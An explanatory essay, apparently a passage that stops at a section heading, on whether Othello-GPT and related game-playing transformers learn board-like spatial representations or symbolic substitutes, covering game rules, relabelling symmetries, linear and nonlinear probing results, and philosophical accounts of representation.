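# Do models learn spatial representations or abstract symbolic substitutes?

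## The question, the game and the basic ideas

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues written records of Othello, a two-player board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on strings of moves such as "E3 D3 C5", without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They found that its moves were almost always legal, and that they could work out the contents of each square from the numbers inside the network. Researchers call this kind of internal state a *world model* because it tracks the situation behind the data, here which discs lie where, and the network uses it to make predictions.

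Squares on an Othello board can be next to each other, in line with each other or between other squares, and the rules of the game depend on these spatial relations. We can't tell from legal moves alone whether the network has learned something laid out like the board or only a set of rules over 60 arbitrary labels that produces the same moves. The same question arises for a language model that gives correct directions across a city, and philosophers and psychologists asked versions of it about people long before such models existed.

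### How Othello works

Black and White play on an eight-by-eight grid with a shared stock of discs, each black on one side and white on the other. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the letter gives the row and the number gives the column, so C4 lies directly below B4. At the start, Black holds D4 and E5, and White holds D5 and E4. Black moves first. Each move places a disc on an empty square and must trap at least one opposing disc. Opposing discs are trapped when they fill the line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs along a row, column or diagonal. Trapped discs turn over and change owner. A player who can't trap any discs misses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever owns more discs wins.

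In the move sequence "E3 D3 C5", for example, Black's E3 traps E4 against E5, so E4 turns black. White's D3 traps D4 against D5, so D4 turns white. Black's C5 then captures in two directions, trapping D5 against E5 down the column and D4 against E3 along the diagonal. The middle of the board now looks like this, with a star wherever White may move next.

```
     3  4  5  6
C    .  .  B  .
D    W  B  B  *
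E    B  B  B  .
F    *  .  *  .
```

White has one disc left, on D3. White can legally play only D6, F3 or F5, the empty squares just past the lines of black discs that start next to D3. The other 54 empty squares are illegal.

Very little of this can be read directly from the list of moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts the rules into three conditions: the square must be empty, the move must flank opposing discs, and it must be the mover's turn. Emptiness is easy to check, since a square already in the list is full. Flanking is much harder to check because it depends on who owns each disc now, and a disc can change owner many times after it is placed. The list also doesn't record who made each move, and a missed turn breaks the alternation of colours.

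### The network and its training

Othello-GPT has the same basic design as the language models behind chatbots but is far smaller. Such models take in and produce *tokens*, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. Here each token stands for one square. There are 60 tokens for the board's 64 squares because the four central squares are full from the start. The token for A4 is number 4 in the vocabulary and the token for H6 is number 58, but these numbers are only labels. Each token has its own list of 512 numbers, which starts at random values and changes during training. The network isn't given the fact that C4 lies below B4, so it would have to learn this during training.

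The network is a *transformer*, a stack of layers (here eight) that each revise those lists in turn. In each *layer*, an attention step brings information into each position from earlier positions in the sequence, and then another step revises the numbers at each position separately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes this as parallel streams, one per token, which every layer reads from and writes back to. The 512 numbers at one position after one layer are the *activations* there. They change with every input, whereas the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms what it receives, stay fixed after training. It is often convenient to treat the activations as coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, where some points are close together and others far apart. This space has no built-in connection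 with the space of the board, and conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion.

After the last layer, a final step converts the activations at the latest position into 60 probabilities, one for each token. The network is trained by *next-token prediction*, in which an algorithm compares these probabilities with the move that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that move more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the actual move. After "E3 D3 C5", that move can only be D6, F3 or F5. If the three occur equally often, the average penalty is lowest (ln 3, about 1.10) when the network gives each a probability of one third and the other 57 tokens zero. Training therefore rewards the network for finding the whole set of legal moves, even though the task does not specify which moves are legal. However, *Mechanistic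 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model will not learn a distinction that never improves its predictions.

Li and colleagues generated 20 million training games from random legal moves, so that the network had no strategy to learn. As Melanie Mitchell stresses in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, nothing in the training indicated that the tokens referred to an 8×8 board or that two players took turns.

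On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on championship games, of which there were only about 140,000, did worse, at 5.17%. Memory of whole games cannot explain the 0.01% error rate. There are an estimated 10^58 or so possible lines of play, and when Li and colleagues trained a version without any game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, its error rate was still only 0.02%. This is good evidence against memorised sequences but not against rules over labels, because a rule such as "D6 is legal for White if D5 and D4 are black and D3 is white" works equally well whatever the opening was.

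The 0.01% is also a fairly lenient measure, since it counts only the most probable move. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to every illegal move and found that the total stays low for most of the game but climbs to about 7% by move 58. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of various designs on Othello moves, and these learned the game too.

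### A board, or a substitute for one

Accurate prediction does not require a world model of any sort. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. Their own definition therefore concerns what happens inside the network. Applied to Othello, let *w* be the game so far, α(*w*) the list of moves that the network receives, and *f* the part of the network up to some chosen layer. Let φ(*w*) be the *board state*: which squares are empty, and who owns the disc on each of the others. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function *g*, such as a weighted sum, for which

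*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

holds to a good approximation. Two further conditions exclude trivial cases: an equally simple function must not be able to extract the board state directly from the move list, or from the network's output. If the output also depends on the world model, they call the model causal.

This definition is useful, but it covers only the contents of the 64 squares. It leaves open how the internal codes for those squares relate to one another, which is where the two possibilities differ. A *spatial representation* is an internal code whose own organisation mirrors relations in space (next to, between, in line with), and which the system uses because of that organisation. A *symbolic substitute* is a set of rules over arbitrary labels that gives the same answers without being organised like the space. For example, an Othello program could store 64 named entries and a very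 long list of rules like the one for D6 above. It would run exactly the same if every square were given a different arbitrary name throughout. The program would play without error, and it could easily satisfy the definition of a causal world model.

Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) compares Othello-GPT to a crow outside a window. The crow hears two friends call out their Othello moves, never sees the board, and begins to call out legal moves itself. One of the friends then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the game. When a prankster rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This shows that the crow relies on a record of the game, but the parable assumes that the record has the shape of a board. The prank would have worked just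 as well if the crow had kept its seeds in 64 cups scattered around the garden and learned by rote which cups go together.

Popular accounts tend to skip this step. In the corresponding experiment on the network, researchers flipped a disc in its internal record, and the predicted moves changed to fit. Scientific American reported this as a sign that the network played roughly as a human does, with a board in its "mind's eye". That phrase combines claims about how the code is organised, how the network uses it and what it is about.

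### Is the code organised like the space?

A model represents the board spatially only if there is a *structural correspondence*, a mapping under which relations among the internal codes match relations among the squares. Neighbouring squares might have codes that lie close together, or each square's code might combine a part for its row with a part for its column. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reports row and column structure in Othello-GPT. Reading each square correctly, one at a time, would not establish a structural correspondence, because that can be done even when the relations among the codes don't match those among the squares.

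### Does the computation depend on that organisation?

A network can carry structure that it never uses. Millière and Buckner imagine block letters thrown into a pond. With the right equipment, someone could recover the word they spelled from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a similar case in a network, where one part of the activations contains a world model but all later computation reads from another part. As Millière and Buckner summarise them, mainstream theories of representation therefore require an internal state to do more than carry information. It must also influence behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

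A subtler possibility is that a system uses the information and ignores the layout. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, describes three ways in which a rat might plan a route with *place cells*, neurons that each stand for one location:

- It could keep a list of pairs of places between which it has walked, search the list for chains that link start to goal, and choose the chain with the fewest pairs.
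- It could replay the firing sequences of past journeys, join them up where they meet, and choose the one that takes the least time.
- It could let activity spread from the starting cell to every cell that has fired together with it, and onward from those, until the goal cell becomes active.

Camp allows that all three are computationally equivalent in a sense. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, his reply to Camp and other reviewers, argues that the list-searching rat does not have a structural representation. Which cells fire together may well correspond to which places are close, and may even have determined which pairs went on the list, but the rat plans from the list, so its computation does not depend on that correspondence. On Shea's account, timed replay does exploit the correspondence, but only spreading activity deserves to be called a map.

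The dispute is substantive because the mechanisms fail in different ways and add new locations differently. Camp points out that a list search can miss a route or copy an entry wrongly, which spreading activity cannot do. A new location has to be added to the list one connection at a time, while a map-like system can relate it to all the other places at once. Differences like these make the question testable by experiment, in rats or in networks.

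### What makes the code about space?

A code might be organised like a board, and work because of that organisation, without being about a board. Suppose a game used 64 tones in place of squares, at eight pitches and eight levels of loudness. Each tone in play would belong to Black or White, and a player would capture a run of tones along which the pitch, the loudness or both changed by one step at a time. If the moves were written with Othello's 60 labels, the records would match Othello's token for token. A network trained on them in the same way as one trained on Othello, from the same random starting values, would end up with the same weights, the same internal grid and the same dependence on that grid. Nothing inside the network would determine whether its code was about squares or sounds. *Grounding* is the connection that does determine this, linking an internal code to the things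 it is about and not to anything else with the same structure.

The problem also arises for brains. Shea cites evidence that many of the brain cells specialised for navigation also help with "navigating" relational structures that are not spatial. But an animal's place cells at least respond to where the animal actually is, and Othello-GPT has no comparable link to any board.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term *symbol grounding problem* for the general difficulty of explaining how symbols that connect only to other symbols can mean anything. People blind from birth learn about space without sight, through touch, movement, sound and other people's descriptions, so the absence of pictures from Othello-GPT's training does not by itself settle whether it learned spatial representations.

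## What a list of moves can reveal about the shape of a board

In Number Scrabble, two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9, and no number can go twice. The first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Eight sets of three do this, four with a 5 (1-5-9, 2-5-8, 3-5-7 and 4-5-6) and four without (1-6-8, 2-4-9, 2-6-7 and 3-4-8). The game looks like mental arithmetic until someone writes the numbers in a magic square:

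```
8  1  6
3  5  7
4  9  2
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. Number Scrabble is therefore tic-tac-toe, with each number standing for a cell.

The University of Kentucky's class notes, *Game of Fifteen*, also work backwards from the eight winning sets to the grid. The number 5 belongs to four sets, so it must go in the centre, the only cell on four lines. The numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 belong to three sets each, so they must go in the corners, which leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9 for the middles of the sides. There are four possible places for 1, then two for 3, and then only one for each remaining number. This gives eight grids, all the same grid turned or reflected.

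A record of the games can't show whether someone who plays by arithmetic represents a grid, because a tic-tac-toe player with numbered cells could produce the same record. Three numbers add up to 15 exactly when their cells lie in a line, but the arithmetic player has no equivalent for two cells being next to each other. This difference would matter if the rules changed so that a two-by-two block also won. Someone picturing the grid could find the four blocks at a glance. Their totals are 17, 19, 21 and 23, and other sets of four numbers reach the same totals, so the arithmetic player would have to memorise the blocks one by one. This player has a symbolic substitute for the grid, which works perfectly until the rules change. According to the teaching page *Number Scrabble*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon used the game to show how much the representation of a problem matters in design.

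### Why the names of the squares don't help

Suppose someone shuffles the names of Othello's 60 playable squares before training and applies the same shuffle to every game, so that "E3 D3 C5" becomes, say, "H1 B7 A4". The names would no longer work as coordinates, but the game would be no harder to learn for a network that learns its tokens from scratch.

To see why, start with a network that has already learned the original games. Each token enters it through its own list of 512 numbers and leaves through its own weights in the final step. Nothing else in the network depends on which token is which. If we reassign those lists and weights to match the shuffle, we get a twin that plays the shuffled game exactly as well. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, states this as a lemma:

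*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z* | *c*) = *p*<sub>θ′</sub>(π(*z*) | π(*c*))

Here *c* is the sequence so far, *z* is what follows, π is the shuffle, θ is the original set of weights and θ′ is the reassigned set.

A twin can exist without training ever finding it. But every token's starting numbers come from the same random distribution, so the twin's starting point is exactly as likely as the original's. If two networks start as twins, each training step changes them in matching ways, so they remain twins. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves this for a simpler kind of network under several standard training algorithms. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) relies on the same fact for a simplified transformer, where relabelling the tokens only reorders the weights and leaves the geometry of gradient descent unchanged.

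The names therefore contribute nothing spatial, so any trace of the board in Othello-GPT must come from patterns in the games. This fits Yuan and Søgaard's finding that their seven models learned very similar board features. The argument depends on each square having a single token. If a program split "C4" into "C" and "4", squares in the same row or column would share a token, and the names would reveal much of the grid.

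A network without this help needs more data. The 2020 proof includes an example task that resembles classifying image textures. A convolutional network, which is designed for images and has the closeness of neighbouring pixels built in, can learn the task from a fixed number of examples, regardless of input size. Any learner that is unaffected by shuffling needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the input size.

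A network that treats labels as arbitrary can still learn structure. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn addition on a clock face with *p* hours. To such a network, "8" is as arbitrary a label as "C4". Early in training, the way it compares inputs hardly changes, and it can't generalise unless it has been trained on some constant fraction of all the possible sums. Later it develops new internal features, and the fraction it needs shrinks as *p* grows.

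### What captures fix and what they leave open

If the squares' names contain no geometric information, any such information in a list of moves must come from the rules for capturing. Those rules depend only on which squares share a line and their order along it.

We can write all the geometry that Othello uses as the opening position and 38 lists of squares, one for each of the eight rows, eight columns and 22 diagonals of at least three squares. We leave out shorter diagonals because a capture needs at least three squares in a line. It doesn't matter which way we read each list.

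The lists of moves don't include physical distances or angles. If we printed the board on a rubber sheet and stretched it, or slanted it so that rows and columns no longer met at right angles, the same games would be legal and their records wouldn't change. On a real board, C3 is about 1.4 times as far from A1 as C1 is, but both are two steps away, and only the steps affect play.

The moves do rule out boards with a different pattern of lines. In *Reversi*, a history of Othello and its predecessor, Keller mentions that the game also works on hexagonal cells arranged in a parallelogram. With eight cells on each side, such a board would have 64 cells, like Othello's, but each interior cell would lie on three lines instead of four. Play would be the same as on a square board without captures along one of the two diagonal directions. Different moves would be legal, so the game records would differ.

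The records also lack direct evidence about parts of the board. The four central squares have no tokens, yet ten of the 38 lines run through them, so a network has to infer from the legality of other moves that something lies between D3 and D6. A2 and B1 touch diagonally, but their diagonal contains no other squares, so no capture runs along it. A set of capture rules would have no entry for this pair, but a code laid out like a board would still place them diagonally next to each other because of where it places their neighbours.

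The order of moves also gives a rougher clue to which squares are close together. Each new disc must touch an old one, so games spread outwards from the centre and neighbouring squares tend to fill at similar times. A network could therefore represent neighbouring squares similarly without having learned which squares form lines, which makes measurements of its internal geometry harder to interpret.

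### Turning and reflecting the board

The relabelling argument covers all 60! shuffles, which change the records without making them harder to learn. Very few shuffles leave the whole set of legal games as it was. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give a general criterion. Let *R* be the set of token combinations on which a task depends. A relabelling π preserves the task if, for every combination *w*,

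*w* ∈ *R* ⇔ π(*w*) ∈ *R*

Some tasks meet this condition under every relabelling, such as repeating whatever followed the same token last time. Othello does not, because its lines connect particular squares. Only eight rearrangements of the 64 squares turn the set of 38 lists into itself, and these are the eight symmetries of a square. The opening position then excludes half of them:

| Change to the board | "E3 D3 C5" becomes | Opening discs |
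|---|---|---|
| None | E3 D3 C5 | Same |
| Half-turn | D6 E6 F4 | Same |
| Reflection in the diagonal A1–H8 | C5 C4 E3 | Same |
| Reflection in the diagonal A8–H1 | F4 F5 D6 | Same |
| Quarter-turn clockwise | C4 C5 E6 | Colours swapped |
| Quarter-turn anticlockwise | F5 F4 D3 | Colours swapped |
| Left–right reflection | E6 D6 C4 | Colours swapped |
| Top–bottom reflection | D3 E3 F5 | Colours swapped |

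The first four versions are all legal games. The others begin with illegal moves, because Black still moves first but the discs that Black needs now belong to White.

Li and colleagues give "C4 is below B4" as an example of a relation that they left the network to discover. Strictly speaking, it can discover only that the two squares share a side rather than just a corner. Reflecting the board in the A1–H8 diagonal swaps rows and columns but leaves the set of legal games unchanged, so the network can't learn from any number of games whether the letters name rows or columns.

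The symmetries also limit what we can conclude from the experiment that left out every game opening with C5. The four legal first moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4, and the four symmetries that preserve the starting position turn each of them into the others. The missing quarter of the game tree was therefore a copy of each remaining quarter with the squares relabeled, so the test didn't withhold any new kind of position.

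Those four first moves differ from the usual ones. In *Rules and notation*, a chapter of Brian Rose's Othello handbook, Black starts on d5 and e4, and the legal first moves are c4, d3, e6 and f5. The two sets have no move in common, so no game is legal under both conventions. Reflecting the board left–right or top–bottom removes the mismatch, but swapping letters and numbers doesn't. The mismatch may come from chess notation. Most Othello organisations put a1 at the upper left, whereas FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation* numbers the rows of a chessboard upwards from White's side. If we number an Othello board that way, the usual opening position gives the four moves of Li and colleagues.

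The choice of notation makes no difference to a network that learns from scratch, but it matters to anyone who tests a trained one. Lee and colleagues illustrate Othello-GPT's training data with a game that begins D3, E3, which is a normal opening in the handbook's notation but illegal in Li and colleagues' notation.

### Legal moves that nobody plays

Our assumption so far, that the records contain enough games to show what is legal, fails for expert play, however many games are recorded. The handbook warns against the squares diagonally next to the corners (B2, B7, G2 and G7). An early move there almost always lets the opponent take the corner, and a disc in a corner can never change owner. Good players make such moves only when they have to. Suppose that B2 is legal in some position but so bad that no expert would play it. The records will then fit the real rules of Othello and a version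 that forbids B2 in that position equally well. Training favours the second version, because a network lowers its penalty by giving no probability to moves that never occur.

People who watch Othello would probably guess the real rules quite soon, but their expectations about what rules are usually like would help them. Some games would still be harder. In chess, a pawn that reaches the far side may become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Strong players nearly always choose the queen, so a spectator might wait a long time to find out that a bishop is allowed.

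Random games avoid the bias because every legal move has some chance of occurring, but they don't remove the gap altogether. Twenty million games contain at most 1.2 billion positions, compared with roughly 10^58 lines of play. In most positions, the moves a network predicts as legal depend on its *inductive bias*, the way it tends to extrapolate from its training examples.

The higher error rate of the network trained on championship games is more likely due to a shortage of data, since it had only about 112,000 training games, than to the narrowness of expert play. A network that had learned overly strict rules from narrow play would reject legal moves, but Li and colleagues counted only illegal predictions.

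### What "learning the space" can mean

The philosophical paper *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the convention that links each token to a square as a "bridge principle", part of what connects the network's internal model to the game. The games don't contain this convention. From moves alone, a network can learn at most which squares are neighbours, which squares share a line, and their order along it, all up to the four symmetries. It can't learn which way is up, how wide the squares are, or even that they are squares rather than musical tones. Some philosophers object that a match in structure is too easy to achieve to count as representing anything.

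Even within these limits, a network could store what it learns in very different ways. It could have a separate rule for each of the 960 possible combinations of a playable square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. One such rule is that White may play D6 if D5 and D4 are black and D3 is white. Or it could give each square a row number and a column number, and find every line by repeating one of eight steps, such as "one down, one right". In the second case the internal code is organised like the board, and the computation depends on that organisation. Both methods give the same predictions in every game, so the training penalty is the same for both, and any tendency to learn one rather than the other must come from the network's inductive bias.

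## Reading the board from the network's activations

To find out whether Othello-GPT stores the board, researchers use *probes*, small classifiers that they train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. For a probe of the square D5, they run the network on many games and save the 512 activations after one layer at each move. They label each set with what D5 contained at that point, which a short program can work out from the rules. They then train the probe to predict the label from the 512 activations, without changing the network.

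A *linear* probe uses only weighted sums:

*p*(*x*) = softmax(*Wx*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, and *W* is a table of weights with three rows of 512, one row for each possible state of the square. Multiplying each activation by the corresponding weight in a row and adding the results gives that state's score, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *W* to reduce the same −ln *p* penalty used to train the network. Each of the 64 squares has its own weights at each layer, and the relevant measure is the probe's accuracy on positions it did not train on.

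A probe's score means little without a baseline. On average about 30 of the 64 squares are empty, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right 47% of the time. A weighted sum over the move list is enough to tell which squares are occupied, so a probe could recognise every empty square, guess the colour of each disc at random, and be right about 73% of the time, even if the network had not worked out a single capture. If the activations merely preserved the list of moves, a powerful probe could also replay the game itself and produce a board that the network never computed.

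The usual control is an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Its activations contain some information about the moves, in scrambled form, but nothing learned about Othello, so a probe's accuracy on them measures how well the probe itself can work out the board from the moves.

### A failure and a partial success

Earlier work on chess, such as *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), prompted language models for moves to test whether they keep track of the board. Li and colleagues instead tried to read the board from the network's activations. Their linear probes did badly, getting 20.4% of squares wrong even at the best layer, compared with 26.7% for probes of an untrained network.

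They then tried a two-layer probe:

*p*(*x*) = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

The nonlinear probe takes weighted sums, replaces any negative results with zero (the ReLU step), and takes weighted sums again. Its error rate fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer. On an untrained network the error rate stayed above 25%, so the probe was probably not computing the captures itself. On the network trained on championship games, its lowest error rate was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT does represent the board, in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

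They split individual positions at random between training and testing, so positions from the same game could end up in both sets. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because later studies that held out whole games for testing also got high accuracies.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the conclusion about weighted sums in less than a year. It used linear probes again, but with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. After "E3 D3 C5", for example, White is to move, so the white disc on D3 counts as "mine". If White then plays D6, the disc stays white but becomes "yours", because it is now Black's turn.

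With the old labels, the best linear probe was right about 75% of the time. With the new ones, accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer tested to 99.6% at the best layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network and found that the new labels raised accuracy by almost as much, from 75.8% to 99.5%.

It takes only a little algebra to see why the labels matter so much. Suppose the activations contain a number *m*, which is +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a number *t*, which is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe has to work with a score of the form

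*am* + *bt* + *c*

The linear probe's score averages *c* over the two cases in which the disc is black, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also over the two in which it is white, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no choice of weights can put both black cases above both white ones. A two-layer probe can separate them, since ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The linear probe's 75% accuracy with the old labels is close to the 73% from recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest at random, which is what we'd expect if the probe could barely detect colour.

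In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious categories for this network, because it predicts moves for both players and the capturing rule is the same for each once we swap the colours. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A probe may fail because the information is missing, or because the researcher chose categories that the model doesn't use.

The warning also applies to space. Othello-GPT doesn't have to use rows and columns as its axes, so if a probe for row numbers failed, the network might still have a good map with its axes along the diagonals.

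### What the network adds to the list of moves

Nanda and colleagues compare their 99.6% accuracy with two baselines. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%, and a linear probe on an untrained network gives about 35%. The second figure is oddly low, since always answering "empty" would do better and Li and colleagues got more than 70% from an untrained network with the old labels. It probably reflects how the probe was trained more than what the activations contained.

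A more demanding baseline comes from Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg gave classifiers a summary of the moves: whether anyone had played on a square, which player, and how long ago. This is the board as it would look if no disc ever turned over. The classifiers were right about 80% of squares with the old labels and 81% with the new ones. Since the full list of moves determines the board completely, the highest possible score is 100%, and Garg measures how much of the gap a probe closes:

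*U* = (*A* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

Here *A* is the probe's accuracy and *F* is the baseline, or "floor". The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, which is below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. Garg's two-layer probe for black and white closed only 45%, but it was trained on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues' probe, whose 98.3% accuracy would close about 90%.

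This is much better evidence than the comparison with an untrained network because it isolates the hard part, the effect of captures, which is most of what the network adds to the list of moves. As Garg points out, the baseline could still rise if someone found a simple rule of thumb that predicts many captures without simulating them.

### Chess and poker

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studies chess, which has more kinds of piece than Othello. Karvonen trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games between human players, and more than 99% of the networks' moves were legal. Karvonen then trained a linear probe for each square to choose among 13 possibilities, either empty or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. On 10,000 games that neither the networks nor the probes had trained on, the best probe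 correctly classified 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for untrained networks.

The "mine" and "yours" pattern also appeared in chess. Karvonen had to train one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) confirms that linear probes fail when they label pieces by fixed colours. The same paper tested whether easy squares had inflated the results. Leaving out blank squares and the starting position lowered the linear probe's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, only from 0.99 to 0.98.

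These chess networks learned from human games, so training on random games isn't necessary for the board to be readable from a network's activations. This fits the suspicion that the championship version of Othello-GPT was limited mainly by a shortage of games, since Karvonen had about 120 times as many. But chess is a less pure test of whether models learn spatial representations, because these networks read one character at a time. A square name such as "e4" is split into its column and row, which reveals much of the grid.

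Karvonen also probed for player skill, which is not part of the board state. A linear probe could tell games by weaker players (rated below 1550) from games by stronger ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Representing skill is useful to the network because it helps predict the next move in human games.

In poker, each player sees only part of the situation. For *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, and got about 80% with a linear probe and 98% with a two-layer one. The rank depends on only a few cards, so the two-layer probe might be working it out from the cards itself. A comparison with an untrained network could rule this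 out, but the paper doesn't report one. The information was also clearest in the early layers, where the network has done little processing of the cards.

They also probed for the player's chance of winning, which they estimated by simulation with the opponents' cards hidden. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with these estimates, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. This suggests that the network tracks something about the strength of a hand under uncertainty, but the evidence is much weaker than for Othello or chess.

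### Could a probe rebuild the board from the legal moves?

All the Othello results could be explained without assuming that the network represents a board. Any network that predicts legal moves well must contain information about which moves are legal. A probe could work out the board from this information, because the legal moves in a position reveal a lot about who owns which disc. On this view, the probes add little to what we knew from the network's predictions. Successful edits to the apparent internal board wouldn't rule this out, because an edit might work by changing the stored list of legal moves to match the new position.

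This objection is strong early in the game. After "E3 D3 C5", the board has seven discs, and White can play D6, F3 or F5. Changing the color of any one disc changes White's legal moves. For example, if C5 were white, F2 would become legal, and if E4 were white, F5 would become illegal. So someone who knew which squares were full and which moves were legal could rule out every board that differs from the real one only in the color of one disc.

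Late in the game, the legal moves contain far too little information to determine the board. With ten empty squares left, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of legal moves, but each of the 54 discs could be black or white. Changing a disc's colour usually doesn't affect which moves are legal. Nanda and colleagues report that their probes get worse towards the end of the game, as we would expect if the objection were right, but the decline can't be very large. Garg's linear probe misclassified only 1.4% of squares in positions from all stages of play. Even if every error fell in the last third of the game, the probe would still have classified about 96% of squares correctly there.

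The objection is also weaker because a linear probe is enough to read the board. A two-layer probe could combine clues such as "D6 is legal, so either D5 is black or C5 is", but a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can only add up the evidence from each legal move. Linear probes can also detect facts that the current legal moves don't settle. Nanda and colleagues trained them to identify the discs that had just turned over, with an F1 score of up to 97%.

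*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports linear probes that were right about 99.4% of squares. The two directions that each probe relied on were then deleted from the activations, and a new probe was trained on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, no better than picking one of the three labels at random. If the board were only implicit in the legal moves, we might expect some clues about each square to survive elsewhere in the activations. The exact figure is hard to interpret, though, because it is again lower than the score for always answering "empty".

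The order in which the board and the legal moves become readable across layers is limited evidence that the network works out the moves from the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's final step, applied early, picked out exactly the legal moves. The board usually came first, as expected if the network works out the moves from it. From about move 30, however, the legal moves sometimes came first, increasingly often as the game went on. They suggest that the network may use simpler shortcuts late in the game, when most of the empty squares are likely to be legal. The comparison also favours the board, because probes were specially trained at each layer to read the board but not the legal moves. Cao and colleagues show that trained linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves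 by the fifth layer.

Changing the rules gives a better test. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) invented a game in which a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs, and captured discs disappear. A legal move in this game implies only that at least one neighbouring disc belongs to the mover, and a disc with no empty squares around it has no effect on the legal moves. Chawla and colleagues found that linear probes could still read the board accurately. To make the argument stronger, we'd want separate accuracy figures for the surrounded discs.

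For a chess network, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares the small change in activations that most affects a board probe with the one that most affects the next-move prediction. The two changes are almost at right angles. This counts against both the idea that the probe rebuilds the board from the predicted moves and the idea that the network predicts moves from the board that the probe reads. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so the result shows that the two lack a strong link, not that they are unusually separate. Hazineh and colleagues similarly found that a one-layer Othello network had a readable board but did not seem to use it to choose moves.

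Two further measurements would come close to settling the question for Othello. The first is to add the current legal moves to Garg's summary of the game and retrain the same classifiers. If they reached 99%, the probes' success could be explained without a stored board, but if they stayed near 81%, the objection would fail. The second is to score the probes only on discs whose owner makes no difference to any legal move. The probes should do about as well on these discs as on the rest if the network tracks the board, and much worse if it tracks only legal moves.

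On the present evidence, the objection probably explains some of the accuracy in early positions but little of it in later ones. Yuan and Søgaard consider their method, which doesn't depend on probes, more direct.

### Sixty-four separate readings

Even if Othello-GPT keeps a record of who owns each disc, the accuracy of the probes doesn't show whether that record is laid out like a board. Each square has its own probe weights, which training fits to that square's labels alone. If we shuffled the names of the squares, we would get the same 64 sets of weights in a different order and the same average accuracy, so that average can't measure which squares are next to each other or in line.

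Chawla and colleagues trained a network on Othello games with scrambled square names. It scored 0.994, where 1 is perfect prediction, and a network trained on the ordinary names scored 0.995. Linear probes could decode the board from the activations of both networks. But probes can also decode a chess player's skill, which has no location, so any evidence of spatial representation has to come from the relations among the probes' readings of the 64 squares.

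## Whether neighbouring squares are stored near each other

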